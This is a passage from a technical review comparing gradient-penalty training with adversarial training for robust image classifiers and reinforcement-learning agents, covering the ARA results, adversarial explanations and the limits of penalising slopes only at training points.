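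| Adversarial training | Slope penalty | Clean accuracy | ARA | BTR ARA | Estimated accuracy at RMSE 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 0.1 | none | 88.6% | 0.0077 | 0.0205 | 52% |
| Minimal, ε = 0.1 | none | 73.8% | 0.0121 | 0.0199 | 59% |
| Minimal, half-half, ε = 0.1 | none | 84.4% | 0.0126 | 0.0179 | 65% |
| Minimal, ε = 0.25 | none | 74.6% | 0.0151 | 0.0256 | 62% |
| Minimal, half-half, ε = 0.25 | none | 83.1% | 0.0132 | 0.0204 | 65% |
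| Minimal, half-half, ε = 0.1 | target 1.007 | 79.0% | 0.0163 | 0.0306 | 66% |

The combined network in the first table used minimal half-half training with ε = 0.1 and a target loss of 1.5. The network in the last row of the second table has the same settings except for a milder target of 1.007, and it looks like the better compromise. Its clean accuracy is 10.6 points higher, and its estimated accuracy at the usual limit is the highest in either table. On the straight-line estimate, it overtakes the standard adversarially trained network at an RMSE of about 0.006, which is inside the usual limit, while the first combined network does so just outside it. But its lead over minimal half-half training alone is only about one point at that limit, and the estimate isn't precise enough for such a small difference to mean much.

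Woods and colleagues combined the minimal method with the penalty at a target of 1.5 and found that both parts of the method mattered. The ARA fell from 0.0197 to 0.0164 with standard steps instead of the minimal search, and to 0.0163 with ε at 0.01. They also tried replacing the adversarial images with random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. At nearly the same target loss, accuracy was 78.9% and the ARA was 0.0135 with noise, compared with 79.0% and 0.0163 with adversarial images and 80.2% and 0.0131 with the penalty alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from searching for harmful changes, which random noise rarely produces.

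### At equal clean accuracy

Comparing a network at 68.7% clean accuracy with one at 87.4% gives little evidence of which method is better, because both can trade accuracy for robustness. Woods and colleagues therefore also compared the best results at similar clean accuracy, and found that adversarial training alone matches or slightly beats the slope penalty alone on ARA.

The tables support this. Minimal half-half training with ε = 0.25 reached 83.1% accuracy and an ARA of 0.0132. The closest penalised network reached 82.5% and 0.0129, but needed twice the width. Minimal training without unaltered images had an ARA of 0.0151 at 74.6% accuracy, while the penalty with its target at 1.5 had the same ARA but only 68.7% accuracy.

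The penalised networks do better on BTR ARA, scoring 0.0286 against 0.0204 in the first pair and 0.0423 against 0.0256 in the second. Woods and colleagues interpret this geometrically, arguing that adversarial training steadies the loss in the direction of steepest increase, while the slope penalty steadies it in every direction. That would explain why the benefits of the two methods add together when they are combined. But an attacker only has to make another class rank first, so ordinary ARA is more relevant to security, and on that measure the penalty has no advantage over adversarial training. The reasons to use the penalty are that it needs about a third of the computation of a seven-step attack and that it improves resistance further when combined with adversarial training.

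### ImageNet, COCO and the 2.4-fold claim

On ImageNet, ordinary training of a ResNet-18 gave 65.6% accuracy and an ARA of 0.0004. The penalty with a target loss of 3.1 gave 45.5% and 0.0041, and adding minimal half-half training with ε = 0.1 gave 42.2% and 0.0053. If accuracy falls linearly with L2 distance, it reaches chance level at about 0.5 for the ordinary network, 7.0 for the penalised one and 9.8 for the combined one. On the same assumption, the combination is more accurate than the penalty alone beyond a distance of about 1.5.

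Both defended networks lost at least 20 points of clean accuracy, much more than the mildly penalised networks lost on CIFAR-10. No ImageNet run used adversarial training alone, so the results don't show whether the penalty was worth adding there.

The abstract compares the 0.0053 with an ARA of 0.0022 for randomised smoothing and reports a 2.4-fold improvement over the previous state of the art. Woods and colleagues calculated the 0.0022 from results in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which presents a method for proving, with high confidence, that no change below a given size alters a decision. They don't specify whether they used certified accuracies or accuracies under attack, but certified accuracies are more likely, since the purpose of the method is to provide the proof.

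If so, the comparison divides an upper bound from attacks by a lower bound from certificates, so 2.4 is an upper bound on the true improvement, which may be well below that.

The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that the comparison depends on how robustness is measured. Woods and colleagues give randomised smoothing an ARA of 0.0065 and their own adversarially trained network, which has no slope penalty, 0.0107. By the same reasoning, adversarial training would be a 1.6-fold improvement on smoothing. Part of the gap on ImageNet could likewise come from comparing attack results with proven guarantees. The difference in network size works in smoothing's favour, because Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, about three times the size of the ResNet-18, and Woods and colleagues note that larger networks tend to be more robust. A fair test would run the same attack on both networks.

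The third dataset was COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with the objects marked. Woods and colleagues cut out each object as a separate 96 × 96 pixel image. The objects fall into 80 classes. Always answering "person" would be right for 31.4% of the images, so only accuracy above that level counts towards the ARA.

| Training on COCO | Clean accuracy | ARA | BTR ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
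| Ordinary | 77.3% | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| Adversarial training | 60.8% | 0.0025 | 0.0089 |
| Slope penalty | 45.2% | 0.0029 | 0.0278 |
| Both, half-half | 45.2% | 0.0029 | 0.0250 |

Adversarial training would be the better choice for most uses, although Woods and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone gave the best overall result. The penalty's lead over adversarial training in ARA is small, and the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 15.6 points. The penalised network is only 13.8 points more accurate than answering "person" every time. On the straight-line estimate, the adversarially trained network is more accurate up to an RMSE of about 0.011, or an L2 distance of 1.8 at this image size.

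Adding adversarial training to the penalty did not help on COCO, though it did on the other two datasets. Woods and colleagues first blamed the large number of images of people, so they retrained with rarer classes weighted more heavily. The ARA was 0.0055 with the penalty alone and 0.0054 with both, so the imbalance wasn't the reason. (These two areas are larger partly because the guesser's accuracy is lower when the classes are balanced.) They now suspect that the cut-out images overlap too much, since a picture labelled "chair" often also contains a person. If two classes are very close together, no training method can push the boundary far from both.

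### An input-gradient penalty under AutoAttack

A later study of a related penalty used much stronger attacks. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang, with Antonio Torralba, trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the slopes of the classification loss. Swin is a type of vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. It has smooth activation functions, unlike the ReLU networks in most earlier tests of such penalties. The training loss was

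0.8 · ℓ + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · Σ_j |∂ℓ/∂x_j|

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, ε is the attack limit of 4/255 and σ = 0.225 corrects for the scaling of the network's inputs.

In a linear approximation, the worst L∞ attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The second term therefore estimates the possible damage from such an attack. Adversarial training measures this damage by carrying out the attack, whereas the penalty estimates it from the slopes at the unaltered image.

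Both methods started from the same pretrained network and ran for 100 epochs. Adversarial training used three-step PGD. The last three accuracy columns show accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.749 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.848 |
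| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.943 |

The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with 63% of the measured computation, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. At the two smaller attack limits, the gap in robust accuracy was only 0.4 and 1.2 points, though adversarial training used ε = 4/255 and might have done better there with a smaller ε. The gap widened for larger attacks but stayed below ten points up to 32/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, and lowering the classification loss's weight to match, increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

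Training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, and PGD-3 took 3.9 times as long, consistent with the earlier count of passes. The penalty saves less time compared with PGD-3 than with seven-step adversarial training, because PGD-3 uses only three attack steps.

Networks trained with slope penalties have sometimes looked robust only because the attack failed to find harmful changes that existed, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang checked for this in several ways. Doubling the iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and extra attacks with other loss functions added 0.08 points. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy on altered images computed on the adversarially trained network, against 54% under 100-step PGD on the penalised network itself. If the penalised network had merely hidden its gradients, the images computed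 on the other network would probably have done more harm than the direct attack. The 2019 tests of the stochastic Lipschitz loss included none of these checks.

Training with the penalty ran for all 100 epochs without collapsing. Adversarial training with a single gradient step, which relies on the same linear approximation, collapsed on the same transformer. At epoch 57, the network trained with the single-step method withstood 52% of single-step attacks but only 9.78% of attacks with 100 steps. The network trained with the penalty was already 0.8 points ahead just before this collapse.

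On CIFAR-10 the study used a ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Training with the penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, while PGD-3 training gave 69.81% and 42.05%. Both networks' accuracy was about seven points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which again suggests that the penalised network's weaknesses are no harder for PGD to find than the other's. The penalised network had about eight points more clean accuracy and 2.5 points less robust accuracy, so it would be the better choice in many applications.

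Penalising the slopes at adversarial images, instead of at the original ones, raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 56.12% with adversarial training alone to 56.49%. Woods and colleagues found a much larger gain when they combined the two approaches. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang trained for only one epoch, starting from the adversarially trained network, so a full run might produce a larger gain.

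### Smooth activations decide the result

Earlier studies had found input-gradient penalties far weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang attribute much of the difference to the activation function. To isolate its effect, they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, which are similar to ReLU but curve gradually around zero. The swap destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained every version, including the ReLU one, for three epochs before applying either gradient penalties or adversarial training for 50 epochs.

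| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Input-gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

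Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. With either smooth function, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training in robust accuracy and had slightly higher clean accuracy. At this penalty strength, the ReLU network could not reduce the penalty without losing most of its ability to classify. This agrees with Woods and colleagues' results from combining ReLU with a strong penalty. A weaker penalty can still work with ReLU, but it gives less robustness.

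The optimiser also mattered. The slopes change drastically in the first epochs, and training crashed even on smooth networks if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step size to each weight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang used AdamW, which does adapt, with a very low starting rate, and strengthened the penalty gradually over the first five epochs. Woods and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Their controller also introduced the penalty gradually, and it improved clean accuracy.

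### Slopes of the loss and slopes of the logits

The 2024 results don't transfer directly to the stochastic Lipschitz loss, because the two penalties act on different slopes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a mixture of the rows of the Jacobian:

∇ℓ = Σ_i (p_i − t_i) · r_i

Here p_i is the network's probability for class i, t_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and r_i is the gradient of logit i. Each row r_i is weighted by the difference between p_i and t_i. The stochastic Lipschitz loss instead picks rows at random and gives each full weight, regardless of how confident the network is.

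The loss gradient can shrink while the Jacobian stays the same. For example, the Jacobian might have rows (3, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with the first class correct. If the network assigns the classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the loss gradient is (−1.25, 0.5), with a length of 1.35. If the network becomes more confident and the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the gradient is (−0.05, 0.02), with a length of 0.054. That is one twenty-fifth of the earlier length, but the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm is still 12.

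Wu and Li (2024) write in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* that the main difference between the two kinds of penalty is that a small loss brings a small loss gradient, though the network itself may remain steep. A network can therefore satisfy an input-gradient penalty by making very confident predictions on the training images. A logit penalty prevents this and instead favours smaller margins. The transformer's training recipe included label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Both discourage extreme confidence, so they may have kept the input-gradient penalty effective.

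Wu and Li also show how the logit penalty relates to adversarial training. In the linear approximation, an L2 attack of size ε raises the loss by at most ε times the length of ∇ℓ. For cross-entropy this length is at most √2 · ‖J‖_F. Since any number a is at most (1 + a²)/2, the rise in the loss is at most

ε/2 + ε · ‖J‖_F²

The first term is constant, so minimising the classification loss plus a multiple of the squared Frobenius norm minimises an approximate upper bound on the loss under attack. The stochastic Lipschitz loss estimates this norm.

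The bound can be very loose. For the confident network in the example, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.054ε, while the bound allows 12.5ε. Wu and Li acknowledge that the penalty may be too strong at the weight the theory gives, and add an adjustable factor that serves the same purpose as ψ. The input-gradient penalty needs no such bound because it contains the predicted rise itself. This may be one reason it reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet less than the logit penalty did, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show this.

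Wu and Li bound the rise under L∞ attacks by ε times the sum of the absolute values of all slopes. This is another reason to try an exponent z of 1 against such attacks. Their experiments used only handwritten digits.

With 1,000 classes, a uniform draw picks the correct class or its closest rival in one training step out of 500. The loss gradient always includes both, and gives them the largest weights when the network splits most of its probability between them. It also has no sampling noise, because it involves no random draw. The input-gradient penalty is therefore the safer choice for a dataset like ImageNet, and the evidence for it under strong attacks is also better.

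One experiment in the 2024 study did use a randomly drawn logit. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang had noticed that the gradients of robust networks are strongest along the edges of objects, and wanted to know whether this pattern causes robustness or only accompanies it. For each image, they drew a class at random using the network's probabilities, sharpened to favor likely classes even more. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rule draws the three classes 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. They then trained the network so that the drawn logit's gradient lined up with the edges in the image, without limiting the gradient's size.

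The resulting transformer had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Using one random logit per image was evidently enough to change the behaviour of a network with 1,000 classes. The experiment constrained the direction of the gradients, not their size, so it doesn't test the stochastic Lipschitz loss. But the same way of sampling logits could be useful there too, because choosing likely classes more often would mean sampling fewer logits that no attacker would target.

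Both penalties differentiate slopes with respect to the weights, so both need smooth activations, take about five passes per step and probably benefit from an adaptive optimiser and a gradual start. The figure of 51.58% and the ratio to adversarial training do not carry over, because they come from a large pretrained transformer and a penalty on the loss that uses absolute instead of squared slopes.

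### Against the strongest defences

Adversarial training is still the standard that any slope penalty has to meet. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used defence. The strongest ImageNet network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang list is a larger Swin transformer with adversarial training, which had 78.53% clean accuracy and 59.56% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They gave this as the state of the art in 2024, and later networks may well have passed it. The public RobustBench leaderboard ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lists the current record for a given dataset and limit.

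The 2019 networks have no AutoAttack results, so they can be compared with these figures only roughly. A change within the L∞ limit of 8/255 has an RMSE of at most 0.031, so a network's true accuracy under that limit is at least as high as its true accuracy under an L2 limit with that RMSE. For the combined ResNet-44 of Woods and colleagues, the straight-line estimate of L2 accuracy at an RMSE of 0.031 is about 41%.

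This would put it level with the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2024 study, which scored 39.60% and 42.05% in an L∞ test that they were trained to resist. Those networks have many times more weights than a ResNet-44. Such a result is possible, but it is good enough to raise the suspicion that the 450-step attack missed some smaller changes. If it missed more of them in the penalised networks than in the adversarially trained one, the 84% lead in ARA is also too large. An easy way to check would be to run AutoAttack on the public retrained weights listed on ecosyste.ms, at an L2 distance of 0.5 and at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

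## Explaining decisions and training game-playing agents with the penalty

Woods and colleagues wanted smoother networks for robustness, but they had also set out to explain a classifier's decisions, because fields such as medical imaging hesitate to rely on networks that nobody can check. They describe the explanations as the most significant gain from their method, ahead of the improvement in ARA.

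An attack finds a change to an image that makes the network decide differently. With ordinary training, this change is useless as an explanation because faint noise is enough to flip the decision. If training has made the network less sensitive to such noise, the change has to alter something visible, such as a wheel or an ear, and a person can then see what the network relies on. Woods and colleagues call the altered image an adversarial explanation.

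### Building an adversarial explanation

1. Choose a class to explain and a size ρ for the change, given as an RMSE.
2. Start from the unaltered image and compute the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a step of fixed length that raises this probability, and clip the pixel values to the valid range.
4. Repeat until the change is larger than ρ, then shrink it back towards the original image. Alternating between the two moves keeps the size near ρ while the shape of the change improves.
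5. Compare the result with the original, and note the network's new probabilities.

Woods and colleagues found that the smallest change that flips a decision was often too small to show any features, so they instead fix the size and look for the change with the largest effect. Their figures use values of ρ up to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, a ρ of 0.1 is eleven times the usual attack limit.

The same procedure can also lower a class's probability, which gives a negative explanation. With ρ at 0.075, targeting "donut" in a picture of a sandwich added a hole that followed a wrinkle already in the bun. Raising the probability of "sandwich" exposed what look like peppers or tomatoes, and lowering it smoothed the bun's texture. Raising the probability of "horse" added legs.

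At a ρ of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, the explanations from the ordinary ResNet-44 looked like static. Those from the adversarially trained network began to show features, but the "car" and "cat" versions hardly differed. Both networks trained with the slope penalty produced clear features. The straight-line estimate helps explain the difference. An RMSE of about 0.003 reduces the ordinary network to guessing, so a change of 0.15 is nearly 50 times what an attacker needs. For the network trained with both defences, it is only about twice what an attacker needs.

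The explanations need interpretation. In one CIFAR-10 picture that the network correctly classified as a cat, changing the image to raise the probability of "cat" darkened the animal's body and almost erased its face. Woods and colleagues conclude that the face had counted against "cat", perhaps because it was too small for the network to recognise. When they targeted "cat", its probability was 0.31 after the change. When they targeted "truck" with a change of the same size, the probability of "truck" was 0.57. They take this to mean that the picture was closer to a large group of truck images with similar framing.

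Such conclusions about the network are plausible but remain hypotheses. Different features appear at different values of ρ, so a single explanation can leave out a feature the network uses. A second experiment could test these conclusions, for example by enlarging the cat's face in the original image and checking whether the probability rises.

Explanations can also reveal gaps in the training data. On ImageNet, changing an image to raise the network's score for "great white shark" mostly added water. Many of the shark photographs are mostly water, and few other classes have photographs like that, so a network can classify sharks well without learning much about the animal.

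### Distance to a chance-level prediction

Woods and colleagues found that the ordinary ARA was a poor guide to explanation quality, so they instead used the better-than-random (BTR) ARA, which measures the distance to a chance-level prediction.

Suppose a ten-class network gives a picture of a car a logit of 1 for "car", 0.8 for "truck" and 0 for everything else. The "car" logit must fall by 0.2 for "truck" to catch up, and by 0.87 for the probability of "car" to drop below 10%. If the network then learns to recognise vehicles better and both logits rise by 4, the first figure is still 0.2, but the second grows to 2.33. The BTR measure, which uses the second figure, therefore reflects an improvement that the ordinary measure misses.

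The growth soon levels off, however. Once the two vehicles hold nearly all the softmax probability, the "truck" logit only has to exceed the "car" logit by ln 9, or about 2.2, for the car's probability to fall below 10%. The required drop therefore never exceeds 2.4, even if both logits rise further.

The evidence that BTR ARA tracks the quality of explanations is weak. Woods and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 picture, generated explanations for all ten classes with each of four networks, and picked the most compelling explanation for each class. They chose the network trained with both defences seven times, the one with only the slope penalty twice, and the adversarially trained one once, which matches the order of the networks' BTR ARAs. But they had built the networks and knew which was which, and they call for a study with human operators.

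Making explanations clearer can also greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, Woods and colleagues found that stronger penalties gave simpler and more coherent explanations, but the network with the highest BTR ARA, 0.0538, classified 22.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 65.6% for the ordinary network. An adversarial explanation applies only to the network that produced it, so it cannot show why a more accurate, undefended network made the same decision.

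### The comparison with heat maps

Grad-CAM, a common explanation method, uses gradients at a layer near the network's output to colour the regions of an image that support a given class. Woods and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM treats a highly non-linear network as if it were linear, so its map may be valid only for that exact image.

They tested this on a network that looks for lung nodules, small round shadows that may be tumours, in chest X-rays. They reasoned that if the coloured region of the heat map drives the decision, an attack should mainly change that region. In their example, the attack changed other parts of the image, so they concluded that the heat map was unreliable.

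This conclusion is too strong. The network was undefended, so an attacker could exploit slopes almost anywhere in the image. An attack outside the coloured region shows that the decision is fragile, but the region may still have contributed to it.

The comparison on robust networks is more persuasive. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "truck" were mostly the same, while the adversarial explanation for "cat" showed a darker cat and the one for "truck" showed an added truck. Grad-CAM shows where the network finds support for a class, and an adversarial explanation shows which textures and shapes would strengthen that support. Grad-CAM is much quicker, since it needs one backward pass instead of a whole attack, and it doesn't require a specially trained network. The comparison uses a handful of pictures, and nobody measured which kind of explanation better helps people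 predict the network's behaviour.

### Asking people to label the altered images

Because adversarial training with large changes can teach a network the wrong label, Woods and colleagues also tried letting people decide whether an altered image still belonged to its original class. Their program altered training images until a wrong class led every other class by 50 percentage points, then showed each result next to the original. The annotator marked the class as unchanged, changed or unclear. The researchers added the "unchanged" images to the training set with their original labels and trained a new network from scratch.

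| Dataset | Images added | ARA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.0129 |
| CIFAR-10 | 448 marked "unchanged" | 0.0128 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,331 marked "unchanged" | 0.0133 |
| Chest X-rays | none | 0.00057 |
| Chest X-rays | 46 marked "unchanged" | 0.00095 |
| Chest X-rays | 46 drawn regardless of the mark | 0.00049 |

On CIFAR-10, the 1,331 images enlarged the training set by 2.7% and raised the ARA by about 3%, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. The gain is four times the standard deviation reported for ARA, but it comes from a single run and required annotating 2,731 images. The two annotators agreed on only 72 of the 106 images they both saw.

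The X-ray collection has only 247 images, 199 of them for training, so adding 46 images enlarged the training set by 23%. The ARA rose to 1.7 times its earlier value. Adding 46 images at random from the 150 annotated ones lowered it to 0.9 times, so a larger training set alone doesn't explain the gain. Annotators had marked only 46 of those 150 images "unchanged", so a random draw would contain, on average, about 14 of them and 32 images whose labels were doubtful or wrong. The control is evidence that bad labels can do harm, but not that people are better than a program that keeps its changes small enough to preserve the class.

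Woods and colleagues tested on the remaining 48 X-rays and warn that noise may have inflated the factor of 1.7. Two of the paper's three authors did the annotating. They are from a department of electrical and computer engineering, and the paper calls chest X-rays notoriously difficult to read. A medical application would need radiologists to judge whether an altered shadow is still a nodule.

### From single images to simulated futures

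In *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (2024), Woods, Grushin and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. They worked with a modified version of MuZero, an agent that plays Atari games, chess and Go at a superhuman level. They wanted a tool that shows a human decision-maker what would have to be different for the agent to recommend another action.

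MuZero converts its observation, such as a game screen, into an internal state. A dynamics network takes this state and a possible action and predicts the next state, so the agent can simulate several moves ahead. From each state, other networks estimate the policy, which is the probability of choosing each action, and the Q value, which is the total reward to expect from that action.

A classifier has one set of outputs per image, but this agent has a set for every simulated step. The penalty therefore uses two random draws per training example. One picks how many steps τ to simulate, and the other picks an output v from the policy and Q networks at that point. The penalty is proportional to

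Σ_j |∂y_{τ,v}/∂x_j|^1.25

where x_j is an element of the original observation. The slopes thus pass back through all τ simulated steps. Woods, Grushin and colleagues had to change several other parts of the method to make this work.

**Correcting the gradient scales.** In the game Beamrider, a fairly skilled agent may expect a total reward anywhere between 0 and 800, while the probabilities in its policy lie between 0 and 1. The layer that produces the reward estimates needs large weights, which enlarge all the gradients passed back through it. Woods, Grushin and colleagues therefore divide the gradient leaving each final layer by the square root of the sum of that layer's squared weights. Without this correction, an output with weights 100 times larger would have gradients 100 times larger and, even at an exponent of 1.25, about 316 times the penalty.

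MuZero also halves the gradient at every simulated step, so after three steps it is an eighth of its original size. The program compensates by rescaling the outputs before it computes the slopes, then dividing the factor out of the penalty. This keeps the penalty's influence on the weights proportional to the ordinary loss's influence at every depth.

**Capping Adam's step.** They used the optimiser Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. With the penalty, training was often unstable, and gradients occasionally exploded. They report that they solved this by capping the ratio at 100. If any weight's ratio exceeds the cap, the program scales down the whole update until the largest ratio is 100, then multiplies by the learning rate. With Adam's default averaging settings, 0.9 and 0.999, the ratio can't exceed about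 7.3, so a cap of 100 would never take effect. Anyone copying the cap has to choose it to match their own settings.

**Targeting a slope.** The controller for image classifiers adjusts the penalty to reach a chosen training loss. In reinforcement learning, the loss is unpredictable and varies greatly between environments, so the new controller adjusts the penalty to reach a target slope instead. This slope is the sum, over all input elements, of the absolute slopes of the chosen action's log-probability. If the sum is 10, changing every input element by 0.01 can shift the log-probability by at most 0.1 in a linear approximation, which changes the probability by a factor of up to about 1.105. Woods, Grushin and colleagues found this target easy to adjust and surprisingly consistent across environments. However, the controller regulates only an average over training examples, so it doesn't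 guarantee a limit for any single observation.

They lowered the penalty's exponent z from the usual 2 to 1.25 to concentrate the slopes on fewer input elements, which makes the explanations easier to read. Doubling a slope then multiplies its penalty by 2.4 instead of 4. On CIFAR-10, an exponent of 1 had given little more than half the ARA of an exponent of 2, so this choice may have reduced robustness.

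### What the Beamrider test measured

In Beamrider the player steers a ship past obstacles and enemies. With an obstacle approaching from the left, the agent gave "right" a probability of 97%. The explanation for "left" removed the obstacle, and the explanation for "right" added more of them. In another scene the agent gave "left" a probability of 99.9%, and the change that raised it further altered the sector number on the display. A user probably would not have thought to ask about that number, though the agent may have used it only because the probability could barely rise any further.

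The agent trained with the penalty scored 9,135 on average, 1.5% less than the agent trained without it, which scored 9,274. Changing its policy by a given amount took a perturbation with 1.81 times the RMSE needed for the other agent. This gain is modest compared with the one on CIFAR-10, where even a mild penalty tripled the ARA without lowering clean accuracy, though the two measures are not equivalent. Woods, Grushin and colleagues used a weaker penalty than in 2019 to keep the agent playing well.

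They expect the agent's ARA to be significantly higher but did not measure it. A change of policy also does not always lose points, since many moves in a game hardly matter. Measuring the score while an attacker alters the screen would show how much protection the penalty gives. They also ran no trials with human users, so it is not known whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

### Sampled slopes in later control work

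More recent work on control uses similar penalties, mostly for other purposes. In *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, Sonigra and Kumar (2026) wanted an agent to learn from less experience. They used DreamerV3, which also learns to simulate its environment and describes each situation with 32 variables that have 16 possible values each. For each variable, they give the 16 probabilities random signs, add them up, and penalise the squared slopes of the sum. They apply the penalty to a random half of the situations in each batch.

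After a million steps on 18 simulated movement tasks, scores averaged 17.7% higher than without the penalty. Much of this came from one task, a hopping robot, where the score rose from 82 to 197. The average gain on the other 17 was 10.4%. The benefit was smaller when the agent learned from camera images. Training took 1.51 times as long at the default settings, though Sonigra and Kumar consider 1.2 to 1.3 times more typical.

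Sonigra and Kumar's penalty was strongest at the start of training and then decayed, whereas Woods and colleagues found it better to introduce the penalty gradually in image classifiers. The different goals may explain this, since smoothness helps an agent most while it has little data, but a classifier has to keep its slopes small through the end of training. Sonigra and Kumar also calculated the slopes of probabilities with respect to an already encoded observation, so their penalty doesn't directly limit how strongly the raw input affects the agent.

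For robots, a common version penalises the squared slopes of log π(a|s), the log-probability of an action a taken in situation s. Since the robot draws its actions from its policy, likely actions enter the penalty more often than unlikely ones. If a softmax produces the probabilities, a shift that moves all the logits equally adds nothing to the penalty, which avoids one weakness of the Frobenius norm. *DAMP* (2026) uses this penalty to stop a walking humanoid's actions from changing abruptly. The main aim of such penalties in humanoid robots is to reduce oscillating movements, according to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026).

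*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) comes closer to the original purpose. It applies the same penalty to a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and tests the model on images that were shifted, rotated, recoloured or partly hidden. The average success rate was 82.5%, against 80.8% for a comparable method without the penalty. These disturbances were not chosen by an attacker. The method also penalises abrupt changes in behaviour between training updates, so the slope penalty may account for only part of the 1.7-point difference. *RobustVLA* also caps the squared slope to prevent excessively large penalties. Above the cap, the penalty is constant and has no gradient, so it does not flatten the steepest responses.

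## Why small slopes at the training points do not settle the neighbourhood

The stochastic Lipschitz loss makes slopes gentle at the training images, but an attacker moves away from those images, to places where the slopes may be steep. This is the method's main weakness, and a network with one input and one output is enough to show it:

f(x) = max(0, 10(x − 0.01))

Suppose a training point lies at x = 0. The output and the slope are both zero there, so the penalty is zero and has no effect on the weights. Moving the input to 0.05 raises the output to 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, although the slope at x = 0 suggests no change. The penalty would still be zero if the bend were at 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The Half-Huber ReLU is also flat below the bend, so it only lowers the output at 0.05 to 0.16.

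Woods and colleagues acknowledge that even zero slopes at every training point do not guarantee a neighbourhood where the slopes stay zero, so a "loss cliff" could be arbitrarily close. They partly blame the large number of weights, which lets a network fit the training images and still take almost any shape between them. They expected data augmentation and the noise from batch normalisation to help a little, because both vary what the network computes for each image.

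### What would be enough

The change in a function between an image x and an altered image x + δ is the sum of its slopes along the way:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ) · δ dt

In the example, the slope is 0 for the first fifth of the path and 10 for the rest, so it averages 8. Multiplying 8 by the path length of 0.05 gives the 0.4.

For a classifier, let f be the gap between the correct logit and a rival logit, and let m be its value at the image. If the gradient of f has length at most G everywhere within a distance ε of the image, the gap cannot shrink by more than Gε within that distance. The decision is safe if Gε is smaller than m for every rival. With a gap of 3 and an attack limit of 0.5, this guarantee requires the gradient's length to stay below 6 everywhere the attacker can reach.

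The penalty limits the average slope, but this condition is about the maximum. If the squared length of the gradient averages 0.1 over 1,000 training images, at most 100 of them can have a squared length of 1 or more, but a single image could have a squared length of 100 if all the others have zero. Similarly, one logit can be steep while the average over logits is small. Even if the penalty were zero for every image and every logit, it would not constrain the slopes at any other points.

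Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang measured how slopes change away from the images in their two ImageNet transformers, one trained with an input-gradient penalty and one with adversarial training. At clean images, the loss gradient had an average length of 0.31 in both networks, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. They then moved 1,000 images gradually towards their attacked versions. The slopes grew considerably in both networks, but faster in the penalised one. The penalised network had a lower loss than the adversarially trained one very close to the clean image, but a higher loss farther away.

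This fits the penalised network's lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The difference is under five percentage points, so the slopes stayed small in much of the neighbourhood around the images, although the penalty did not guarantee this.

Slopes can also be steeper on new images than on the training images, even without an attack. Woods and colleagues saw this when they doubled the training time, and they suggest that keeping ψ fixed may have contributed.

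### When the attack has no slope to follow

A gradient attack on the example that starts at x = 0 finds a slope of zero and does not move. The function then looks robust up to 0.05 and beyond, although evaluating it at x = 0.05 would show that it is not. This is called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Training with a slope penalty particularly risks this because it flattens the network at the points where attacks tend to start.

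Four checks help to tell real robustness from a failed attack:

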